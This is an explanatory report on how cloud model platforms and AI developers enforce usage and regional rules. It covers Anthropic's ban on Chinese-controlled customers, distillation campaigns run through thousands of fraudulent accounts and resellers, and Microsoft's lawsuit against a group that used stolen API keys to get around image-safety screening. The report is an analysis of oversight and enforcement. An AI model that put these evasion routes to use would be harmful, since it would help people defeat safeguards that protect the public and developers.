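# Cloud platforms as enforcement points for frontier AI safety

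## How frontier models are sold through clouds, and who can cut off access

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. The few companies that do it at global scale are called hyperscalers, and the three that matter most for the sale of American AI models are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each also sells access to finished AI models through a model platform, a service where customers choose among many developers' models and pay through their ordinary cloud bill. Amazon's platform is called Bedrock and Microsoft's is called Foundry. Google's was called Vertex AI for years, but Google Cloud now offers Claude and other partner models under the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

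Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic (developer of Claude) and OpenAI (developer of ChatGPT), sell them directly, but many businesses prefer to buy through a cloud company (the host) because they already have an account there, with logins, security reviews and a spending commitment in place.

Developers set rules on how their models may be used and in which countries they will sell them, and governments are adding more. An enforcement point is a place in the supply chain where breaches of these rules can be both noticed and stopped. Model platforms look like good enforcement points because there are few of them, they hold billing records on their customers, and they can refuse a request almost instantly. But selling through a host also puts a second large company between the developer and the user, and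 when something goes wrong, the developer and the host can blame each other.

Few companies offer hosting on this scale. In July 2025, at the end of its cloud investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market, with Google a distant third. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, identifies the same three companies as the leaders worldwide. It lists the data-center regions that they and the Chinese providers Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent had as of October 2023. Of the 187 regions, spread over 39 countries, 101 offered the graphics processors on which most AI models run, and 49 of those 101 were in China or the United States. Only nine regions offered Nvidia's H100, the most powerful of these chips at the time, and eight of the nine were in the United States. The census is now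 old, counts regions rather than chips, and leaves out Google's own AI processors. It is still relevant to enforcement because a government can impose its rules far more easily on machines in its own territory than on machines abroad.

The models themselves are less tied to a single host. Anthropic sells Claude through all three clouds. OpenAI's models are among what Microsoft calls Azure Direct Models in Foundry, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists special rules for OpenAI models on Bedrock too. A developer that loses one host can therefore turn to others, and a customer usually can too.

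### Following one request

An insurance company that wants to use Claude to summarize claims files, for example, can reach the same family of models through several routes, each with a different division of labor.

| Route | Terms the customer accepts | Who runs the servers | Who may read prompts | Who can stop service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's and Anthropic's | Amazon | Amazon, for a few models | Amazon directly, Anthropic by contract |
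| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon's and Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic | Either company |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Azure Marketplace terms | Anthropic | Anthropic | Either company |
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

To use Bedrock, the insurer opens an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and accepts AWS's terms. If it uses Claude there, it also agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the legal seller of Claude, and Amazon only sends the invoice. In the same catalog, AWS itself sells the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, under licenses that Alibaba posts publicly.

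AWS now switches on most models automatically, but customers must still submit a one-time description of their intended use before using Anthropic's models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). If a company's management account submits the form, every other account in the company gets access too. The form may therefore contain little about the team or product that ends up sending prompts.

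The insurer's software then sends a claims file with an instruction. AWS checks the credentials, passes the text to a copy of Claude on its own machines, and returns the summary. Amazon therefore operates the endpoint, meaning that its servers answer the request. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon keeps each developer's models in a separate internal account that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise state that Amazon hosts and manages Claude on Bedrock, that Google does so on its platform, and that Anthropic generally has no access to what customers send or receive there.

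Amazon does not store the text for most Claude models either. The exception is the Claude Fable line, Anthropic's strongest models on general sale. Under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon can store text from these models for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, but none of it goes to Anthropic. Under the service terms that AWS (2026) published in May, Amazon may give a developer information about a customer's use that excludes the content.

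On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) is mainly responsible for detecting misuse. It may run automated checks for violations of its own rules and the model developer's. If it finds a possible violation, it may write to the account's email address to ask what the customer is doing. It may cut off the customer's access to one model or all of Bedrock for breaking the rules or failing to answer. AWS acknowledges in advice to public agencies that the safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malice from legitimate need, as when a police analyst who pastes in threatening messages looks much like the person who wrote them.

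Anthropic has its own contractual right to suspend a Bedrock customer. But it cannot read the customer's prompts and does not run the servers, so it probably depends on Amazon to provide the evidence and cut the customer off.

Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) opened to all customers on May 11, 2026, reverses this arrangement. The insurer still signs up in the Amazon console, logs in with Amazon credentials and pays Amazon, but Anthropic runs the servers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that an Amazon gateway checks the request, gets a signed token from Amazon's identity service confirming the customer's identity, and forwards the token to Anthropic, whose systems produce the answer. At first, Anthropic could do this processing anywhere it chose. For customer workspaces created since September 18, 2026, it uses Amazon's infrastructure, so the text may never leave Amazon's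 buildings even though Anthropic processes it.

When Anthropic operates the service instead of AWS, it learns more about the customer. Signing up creates an account with Anthropic, which Bedrock does not require, and the insurer has to give its name, type of entity, country and intended use. Anthropic also sets the customer's usage limits. AWS has called both companies independent data processors. Anthropic specifies that it handles the prompts and answers, while Amazon handles billing and identity data. Either company can cut off the insurer on its own, Amazon by refusing the login and Anthropic by refusing the request.

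Some customers can't use this route. Anthropic sends organizations to Bedrock if they need certain US government security clearances or want only Amazon to process their data. These are often defense, government and health customers, so some of the most sensitive uses of Claude happen on Bedrock, where Anthropic sees the least of how its models are used.

Microsoft's platform is closer to the second pattern. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options, and Anthropic operates the models in both. Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure. The rest, including the Fable models and the restricted Claude Mythos models, run only on Anthropic's. In the Azure version, text that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays in Azure storage, but Anthropic's staff review it. Microsoft also says that Anthropic runs the model, processes the data and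 guarantees the level of service. For other models in the catalog, Microsoft manages the hosting and processes the prompts. A customer choosing between two models in the catalog may therefore also be choosing which company monitors its use, perhaps without noticing.

If the insurer buys directly from Anthropic, there is one contract, one operator and one company that can suspend the account. Anthropic still rents computing power from cloud companies, though, and its terms for Bedrock customers let it suspend service if a supplier cuts off something it needs to provide Claude.

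### The levers

The contracts give hosts and developers four main ways to act. One is through platform terms, the general conditions of using the cloud. Under AWS's terms, customers must supply information that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance, must follow its responsible AI policy, and may not try to extract the models. When AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or a material term, it normally notifies the customer and allows two business days to remove it. AWS can act without notice against illegal content or on a government order or request. The removal clause covers what customers store and generate, while separate provisions cover the models in the catalog.

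Delisting means removing a model from the catalog because of its risks or its maker's conduct, rather than retiring an old version. Hosts keep wide discretion to do this. AWS may discontinue Claude Platform on AWS at any time, with prior notice only where practicable. Anthropic warns customers that changes by a host may affect their access, and disclaims responsibility for the host's platform. The drawback of delisting is that even customers who use the model carefully lose access to it.

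Customer vetting is a more selective control, which involves checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with a model. Banks call this practice know-your-customer, and in 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending it to large purchases of computing power. Model platforms ordinarily do little vetting. The Bedrock form and the sign-up page for Claude Platform on AWS both record what the customer writes about itself. Anthropic's terms go further by requiring customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service, but this adds vetting only if someone makes such a request.

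Under the terms on Bedrock, Anthropic may suspend a customer's account if it reasonably believes that the customer is violating its usage policy or its list of supported countries, or that serving the customer is illegal. It promises only reasonable efforts to give written notice, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. These terms let Anthropic act quickly, but they also make it easy to suspend a customer by mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts on Anthropic's own service, and the company complained publicly that it could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably by an automated system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. The evidence for this episode is limited to the customer's account and one trade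 outlet's interpretation of it, but it illustrates a risk of any system of quick private enforcement.

A suspension also applies only to the service that imposes it. Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Anthropic's direct service have separate computing capacity, and Anthropic tells customers that they can use more than one and switch between them during an outage. A suspended customer could try to switch in the same way, unless the companies share information. The terms of Claude Platform on AWS expressly allow both companies to share account and usage information with each other. Bedrock's service terms provide for Amazon to share usage information with the developer.

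All four levers are much weaker for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The parameters are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it on adequate hardware. Amazon's catalog includes Alibaba's Qwen models, for example. If Amazon delisted them, a customer would lose a convenient, well-secured way to use them but could still rent processors from Amazon or another provider and install the same files. Alibaba could not recall the files either. A host can still refuse to rent the hardware, but it would first have to work out what a customer is running on it, which is harder than identifying which customer sent a request for Claude.

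### Two views of the chain

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the companies supplying computing power should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in combating money laundering and airlines do in checking passengers. The paper describes four roles for these companies. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they track how much computing power each customer uses, so that investigators can trace an incident afterward. As verifiers, they check who customers are and whether their activities follow the rules. As enforcers, they may in some cases limit or refuse computing power to a customer that breaks the rules, decline to deploy an unlicensed model, or shut down a system that spreads like a computer worm.

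Heim and colleagues argue that a regulator working through data center owners would have few parties to deal with. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, and the few companies that own such facilities typically each serve several AI developers. The owners also already hold useful evidence. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job uses. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues present all this as a conceptual model and leave much of the legal and international detail to later work. They do stress one weakness, which is that developers may move to countries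 with looser oversight unless many governments take part.

Heim and colleagues' paper is mainly about renting computing power. In a footnote, they exclude services that provide access to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but add that the four roles could still help if governments wanted to regulate such services. This exclusion matters because most business customers on Bedrock or Foundry buy ready-made models.

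Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to burden few companies because it targets jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But a model platform serves ordinary firms, including the insurer, and a harmful request can cost a few cents, so the size of a job is no longer a useful filter.

Detecting misuse of a model also requires different evidence. A host can measure a training run from outside, but a request for help with a cyberattack uses about as much computing power as a request for help defending against one. To tell them apart, a person or software has to examine the text, which cloud customers pay their host to keep private. The privacy-friendly measurements at the center of the 2024 proposal are not much help here.

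In exchange, enforcement becomes somewhat more precise and gains a second enforcer. A host that sells Claude can withdraw Claude alone and leave the rest of the customer's business running, which is an easier step to take than denying the customer a machine, as a host that rents out bare processors would. The developer, which is supervised in the computing-power scheme and hardly checks anyone else, now has a usage policy, a contract with the customer and, on some routes, a view of the prompts. The four roles remain, but two companies share them. On Bedrock, Amazon secures the model, keeps most of the records and does most of the verifying, partly against rules that Anthropic wrote. On Claude Platform on AWS, much of that work moves to Anthropic.

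In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that AI products increasingly come from chains of companies that depend on one another's services, and that a product's effects come from all of them working together. Each company controls only part of the chain and can see only so far along it, a limit they call the accountability horizon. When harm results, it is hard to find who should answer for it, because no single company made the decision that caused it.

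The contracts for Claude largely support this. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into Bedrock and for what comes out, and it classes Claude there as third-party content. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the host's platform, caps most of its liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous 12 months, and leaves customers to judge whether an answer suits their purpose. Each clause is normal in a commercial contract, but together they leave a member of the public who is harmed by a misused model and signed none of these contracts with no obvious party to turn to. A regulator asking who should have noticed the misuse would also get a different answer for each route, and for some routes a different answer for each model.

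The two views are compatible up to a point. If two companies can each stop a dangerous customer, the customer has to get past both, which favors using the clouds. But each company may also leave the work to the other, making it unclear afterward whether either failed. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company that has the evidence also has the authority and a reason to act on it. The host has mixed incentives because it earns money on every request and, in several cases, owns part of the developer. Terms of service cannot show how companies behave under pressure, so the evidence has to come from cases, and five questions help in judging them.

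1. Who could see the problem? Depending on the route this may be the host, the developer, both or neither, and an outsider such as a journalist may see it before any of them.
2. Who had the right to act? A company may hold a clear contractual right and lack the technical means, as Anthropic probably does on Bedrock, or have the means and no clear ground for using them.
3. Who did act, and how fast? A suspension can take minutes once somebody decides on it. The time before the decision is usually the part worth measuring.
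4. Where could the target go instead? It might move to another cloud, to the developer's own service or to an open-weight model, and a cutoff that costs it an afternoon is a different thing from one that costs it the capability.
5. Who answered for the decision? That means a named company or official who gave reasons, offered some way to appeal, and bore a cost if the decision, or the failure to make one, turned out to be wrong.

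## Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic sells Claude only in countries on a published list, which does not include China. Until September 2025, Chinese companies could get around this by buying through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled by owners in unsupported countries, wherever those organizations operate. The change took effect immediately, and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* described it as the first of its kind from a major US AI company. Anthropic wrote the rule alone, but it also has to apply to customers whose accounts other companies manage.

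### The ownership test

Anthropic's criterion is control, and its one definite threshold covers any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 70 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Dublin. The ban covers the Singapore company, but whether it covers the Dublin firm depends on how indirect ownership is counted. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen company 42 percent (0.70 × 0.60), which is under the threshold. But the Shenzhen company can outvote the Singapore company's other shareholders, and the Singapore company can outvote the Dublin firm's, so the Shenzhen company controls the Dublin firm.

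Anthropic did not specify which method applies. It would probably refuse the Dublin firm anyway, because it treats majority ownership as one example of control, not the full definition. Either way, whoever does the checking needs the shareholder records of two companies in two countries, since a Dublin billing address doesn't show who owns the firm.

Anthropic argues that the law in countries like China can force companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where their offices are or what their staff prefer. A foreign subsidiary of such a company could therefore build products on Claude that end up serving a hostile military. It could also help its parent compete with American companies by using Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

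An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The executive also expected some of the business to go to competitors. The estimate is the company's own and gives no time period, but it suggests that majority-Chinese firms were a substantial market for Claude.

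### How the rule reaches cloud customers

The ban also applies to organizations that use Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder. AWS's published terms for Claude allow Bedrock customers to use the model only in compliance with Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy, a separate document that forms part of the agreement. Those terms date from August 18, 2025, 17 days before the ownership rule. Anthropic presumably did not need to rewrite them, because a change to the policy changes what Bedrock customers have agreed to.

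Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which direct customers accept, contain the same clause. In May, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded that the *Commercial Terms* also govern Claude Platform on AWS, the version that Anthropic runs itself.

Anthropic's earlier terms for Google's platform, from March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), and for Bedrock, from September 2024, required customers to use Claude in supported countries but did not mention who owned those customers. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary whose staff worked in Singapore would apparently have complied. Both contracts let Anthropic require the host, which ran the servers, to suspend a customer.

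Microsoft writes the developer's conditions into its own terms for many of the models it sells itself in Foundry, and for some of them it names the developer as a third party with the right to enforce those conditions. One condition bars companies whose main place of business is in the European Union from using certain Meta models, so a host can pass on a rule about where a customer is based. Claude is not among the models in those terms. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so it can apply its own checks there without waiting for Microsoft.

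None of these contracts makes a host responsible for finding out who owns a customer. One clause requires customers to help Anthropic verify their identity, but it ties this duty to the usage policy and does not mention the regional policy. AWS's misuse checks concern what customers do, and its description of them does not mention ownership.

AWS seems to check customers' locations, though the evidence is thin. In *Bedrock Claude model access request failure*, a 2024 thread on an AWS user forum, a customer who could not switch on Claude reported that AWS support had blamed a restriction on the account, and another user suspected that the account was registered in China. If AWS does work this way, the check would block accounts registered in China but not those a Chinese company opens through a subsidiary in another country, such as Singapore.

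OpenAI is in a much worse position than Anthropic. It does not sell directly to Chinese companies either, but Liu reported in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* that the restriction did not apply to Microsoft's cloud in China. In June 2026 Digital Today, citing a cryptocurrency news site, reported that ByteDance, Ant Group, Tencent and Meituan used OpenAI models through Azure. That report is weakly sourced but consistent with Liu's. The two developers' positions probably differ because Anthropic remains the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock, while Microsoft sells OpenAI's models itself and can choose its customers.

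### The distillation campaigns

Five months after the ownership rule, Anthropic published evidence of a problem the rule could not have caught. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models on the answers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the traffic to the laboratory |
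|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, timing against its product plans |

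MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. The accounts averaged only around 670 exchanges each, which need not look suspicious. Individual prompts could look harmless too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as an ordinary business might. Repetition revealed the campaigns, with hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on the same request.

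Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer can observe this kind of switch by watching its own service, but the switch also shows how quickly an organized customer adapts.

Anthropic attributed each campaign with what it called high confidence. It compared internet addresses, examined request metadata (information attached to a request other than the prompt) and looked for shared infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms. Anthropic did not name these partners, so they may have been cloud companies, rival developers or both.

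All the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published its conclusions but not the underlying records. The attribution is plausible because several kinds of evidence agree, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic gave less support for its broader claims that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. The post contains no tests of the resulting models for either claim, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a small amount of material to support the second.

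The laboratories generally bought access to Claude from resellers rather than signing up in their own names. These resellers controlled large networks of accounts across Anthropic's own service and third-party clouds, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

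In response, Anthropic tightened verification for the account types that resellers had exploited most, such as education and startup accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators of abuse with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

### Continued use in 2026

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that well-known Chinese companies were still using Claude. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, had given employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Five employees said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did not provide access itself but had started reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure,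 according to The Free Press Journal's account of the report.

Anthropic wrote the ownership rule for cases like Ant's. If the report is right, Ant, a large and recognizable company, held corporate accounts about ten months after the ban, which suggests that nobody was reliably checking ownership when customers signed up. Even a perfect ownership check would not detect ByteDance's engineers, because an individual subscriber has no shareholders.

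Azure's role is harder to judge. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so it should have been able to see the traffic, while Microsoft would have known more about the customer's business. The reports do not establish whether either company recognized the buyers as Chinese-controlled.

The practices reportedly broke neither US nor Chinese law, only Anthropic's terms, so enforcement fell to the companies. The US rule on remote access to advanced chips, which concerns computing power, came later, in November. Anthropic replied that it was the only frontier developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, and that it worked with partners to find and ban accounts. By then it had reportedly begun asking holders of suspicious accounts for government-issued identification. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting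 Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* that the company had also worked to disrupt the networks that resell access in China.

These measures had not ended large-scale distillation. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of another campaign in mid-June. Press accounts of Anthropic's letter to US senators said the campaign involved thousands of fake accounts and tens of millions of interactions. If that is accurate, it was larger than the three February campaigns combined.

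Detection also damaged trust. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* summarized reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese laboratory. Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described it as an experiment from March to prevent account abuse. After the reports, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code. Undisclosed checks are harder to evade, but customers with no connection to China may wonder what else the software records about them.

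By November, Anthropic had apparently tightened the wording again. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media, described new terms that bar any organization registered or headquartered outside the supported countries, and all of its staff, wherever they are. If Sputnik described the terms correctly, the main addition is that they explicitly cover employees abroad. A host can fairly easily compare a company's registered address with a list, but it is much harder to establish that someone in London works for a company in Beijing.

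### Is ownership the right test?

One objection is that ownership is a poor proxy for risk. A majority-Chinese game studio in Singapore that wants help with bug reports loses access to Claude, while a company with a 45 percent Chinese stake and worse intentions may keep it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that restrictions on models can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers. The fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns support the claim about determined actors, since people who lie about who they are will also lie about who owns their company.

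Anthropic answers that its concern is legal compulsion. A customer may behave well for years and then receive an order from its government, so a good record gives little reassurance. This argument is serious for customers that handle sensitive data or software that others depend on, but weaker for the game studio. Ownership also has a practical advantage over intentions because company records can often establish it. The rule gives Anthropic a clear ground for cutting off a customer, but only once it has identified the owner.

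Critics also see a commercial motive. Anthropic listed competition from Chinese companies among its reasons for the ban, and its terms forbid customers of any nationality to train competing models on Claude without approval. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. After the February accusations, some critics suspected Anthropic of trying to protect its market position by encouraging tighter US regulation of Chinese firms. Others called its complaints about copying hypocritical because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted material.

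The revenue Anthropic gave up is not conclusive evidence of its motives, because a company might accept a loss now to slow down a rival, and it can have commercial and security motives at the same time. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate technique and uses it on its own models, and its February complaint was about fake accounts and breaches of regional limits as well as the copying. In an April 2026 memo, the White House agreed with Anthropic that the threat was serious and promised to work with companies against industrial-scale distillation.

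The strongest practical objection is that bans push people toward resellers. According to a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, summarized in *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, Claude was on sale to developers in China for as little as 10 percent of the usual price. Buyers take considerable risks, since some resellers record their prompts and the models' answers and sell them as training data. A programmer who only wants help with code may therefore be supplying a distillation project without knowing it.

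Resellers may also substitute a cheaper model. The German research center CISPA tested a service advertised as Google's Gemini 2.5 and found that it answered 37 percent of questions correctly on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84 percent through Google's own service. ChinaTalk relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the size of this market is uncertain.

The ownership rule is probably responsible for only a small part of the reseller market. Claude was already unavailable in mainland China before September 2025, and the rule mainly extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries. Resellers also attract buyers with low prices, which some achieve by exploiting free credits and discounts or paying with stolen cards. Access at a tenth of the normal price would attract buyers even where Claude was legal. Still, when a company loses its corporate account and turns to a reseller,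 Anthropic no longer knows the name of the company using Claude.

A cut-off customer can also use a Chinese model. For this reason, The Decoder doubted in 2025 that the ban would have much effect in China. AWS itself sells Alibaba's open-weight models on Bedrock. But the trouble that companies and programmers reportedly took to use Claude suggests that many did not consider the alternatives as good.

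### What several sales channels did to detection

Distillation appears as a pattern across accounts, so detecting it depends on how much traffic one company can see. On its own service, Anthropic can search for similar prompts across thousands of accounts. On Bedrock, it generally cannot read the prompts, and Amazon does not keep them for most Claude models, so there is little to search later. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock* recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of their own records to investigate misuse. But neither company can read these records, and a fraudulent customer has no reason to investigate its own misuse.

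AWS has repeatedly changed what it shares with Anthropic. Under the 2024 Bedrock terms, Anthropic received information about how much a customer used Claude and alerts when someone submitted harmful content, but not the content itself. According to ConductAtlas, on June 10, 2026, AWS began requiring customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to their content being sent to Anthropic for abuse detection, and six days later it added a clause allowing it to tell Anthropic about metadata that products such as Claude Code attach to requests on Bedrock.

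The stated purpose of the second change is to let Anthropic see which of its products people use. It could also aid enforcement, since request metadata helped Anthropic trace all three laboratories in February.

AWS revised the content-transfer terms again in September, and ConductAtlas's summaries conflict on whether the revision kept the consent requirement. In November, AWS's documentation for its European cloud still ruled out sharing stored Fable text with developers. Anthropic, by contrast, reserves the right in its service terms to review prompts and answers for models it designates, even when customers reach them through a cloud. The two documents may come from different months, but a customer or regulator would still struggle to tell from them which company is looking for a campaign like MiniMax's on Bedrock.

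The extra channels also gave Anthropic more sources of evidence. Partners' observations helped it attribute some of the campaigns, and if a reseller uses the same payment card or internet address at two companies, they can find the link only by sharing information. A cloud company may know more than Anthropic about corporate customers such as Ant, because it may already have sales staff, contracts and years of invoices for the same corporate group. But it earns money from these customers, and the published terms do not require it to investigate their ownership for Anthropic.

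Selling through several clouds probably made the campaigns harder to notice but somewhat easier to attribute once noticed. Sharing indicators improves detection only if the recipients act on them, and Anthropic has described what it sends to cloud providers but has not reported how many accounts they closed as a result. Its February disclosure also does not break down the 16 million exchanges by channel, so the share that passed through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's platforms is unknown.

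## Microsoft enforces its terms against customers

Anthropic's ownership rule depends partly on hosts that did not write it and have little reason to apply it. In 2024 and 2025, Microsoft enforced its own rules on its own servers against a group that allegedly used credentials stolen from businesses to make abusive images, and against Israel's defense ministry, a paying customer.

### The Storm-2139 lawsuit

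Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its cloud service Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft runs the servers. A customer's software can identify itself with an API key, a string of 52 random characters that works like a password. Anyone who gets the key can send requests that appear to come from the customer.

According to Microsoft, its AI incident team noticed in July 2024 that someone was using a stolen key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, then saw more stolen keys on an anonymous message board and asked the rest of the company for help. The keys came from accounts that belonged to real businesses, unlike the fraudulent accounts used for distillation. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) places some of these businesses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The thieves apparently found keys that customers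 had left publicly exposed, although Microsoft told the court it did not know how they had obtained all of them.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who made the images. Microsoft alleges that the group produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The number of users is uncertain. The amended complaint lists seven, three of whom apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, but an anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that a single relay service had more than 3,500 users.

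Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It filed under seal, so the defendants presumably learned of the case only after the court had issued a restraining order and let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The court unsealed the case in January 2025.

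The seizure also helped Microsoft gather evidence. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the website would help the company identify the people involved and learn how they made money. Masada is a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings civil cases against cybercriminals. Once the case became public, members of the group guessed online who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others emailed the lawyers to blame their own associates.

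On February 27, 2025, ten weeks after the first filing, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois suspect for a similar reason but kept the right to bring them again.

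In May 2025 Microsoft reported that it was referring more people to law enforcement for criminal charges. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, credits this case with seizing domains and cutting off the group's revenue, but reports no arrests or court judgment. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added similar news here if it had any. The claims against the four defendants therefore appear to remain allegations, and the only evidence that the lawsuit deterred anyone is Microsoft's account of the group's quarrels.

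### Why the host was better placed than the developer

OpenAI had trained the image model, but Microsoft had most of what an investigator needed. Microsoft's software screened prompts and images on Azure, and its records showed which customer's key was used for each request. Azure also attaches a digital label to the images it generates, which helped investigators trace many of them. Microsoft could then revoke the keys and help the affected customers improve their security.

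Microsoft's legal claims also depended on what it owned. It alleged unauthorized access to its computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which required it to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. It counted months of work by staff and lawyers toward that sum, and the value of the service the group had used without paying. Other claims concerned Microsoft's copyright in the Azure software, its trademarks and its contracts. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers would struggle to bring most of these claims.

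This advantage comes from operating the endpoint, not from being a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the keys and logs for the services they run themselves, and could do much the same there. Microsoft's other advantage was a legal unit with long experience of obtaining court orders to seize criminals' websites.

Microsoft's customer agreement was of limited use because the alleged intruders had never signed it, although the businesses whose keys were stolen had. Under the agreement, a customer controls its users' access and is responsible for any use that breaks the rules. Microsoft treated these businesses as victims, which was sensible because penalizing them would have discouraged other customers from reporting thefts.

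Microsoft also could not enforce its terms beyond its own platform. The amended complaint describes what appear to be stolen Google credentials, tools for reaching several other companies' AI services, and a computer on Amazon's cloud that stored the images. Microsoft described OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the internet company Cloudflare as victims too, but it sued alone.

### The Israeli defense ministry

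Microsoft sells software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation to Israel's defense ministry. In early 2025, after press reports, employees and members of the public raised concerns that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's products to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents, and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

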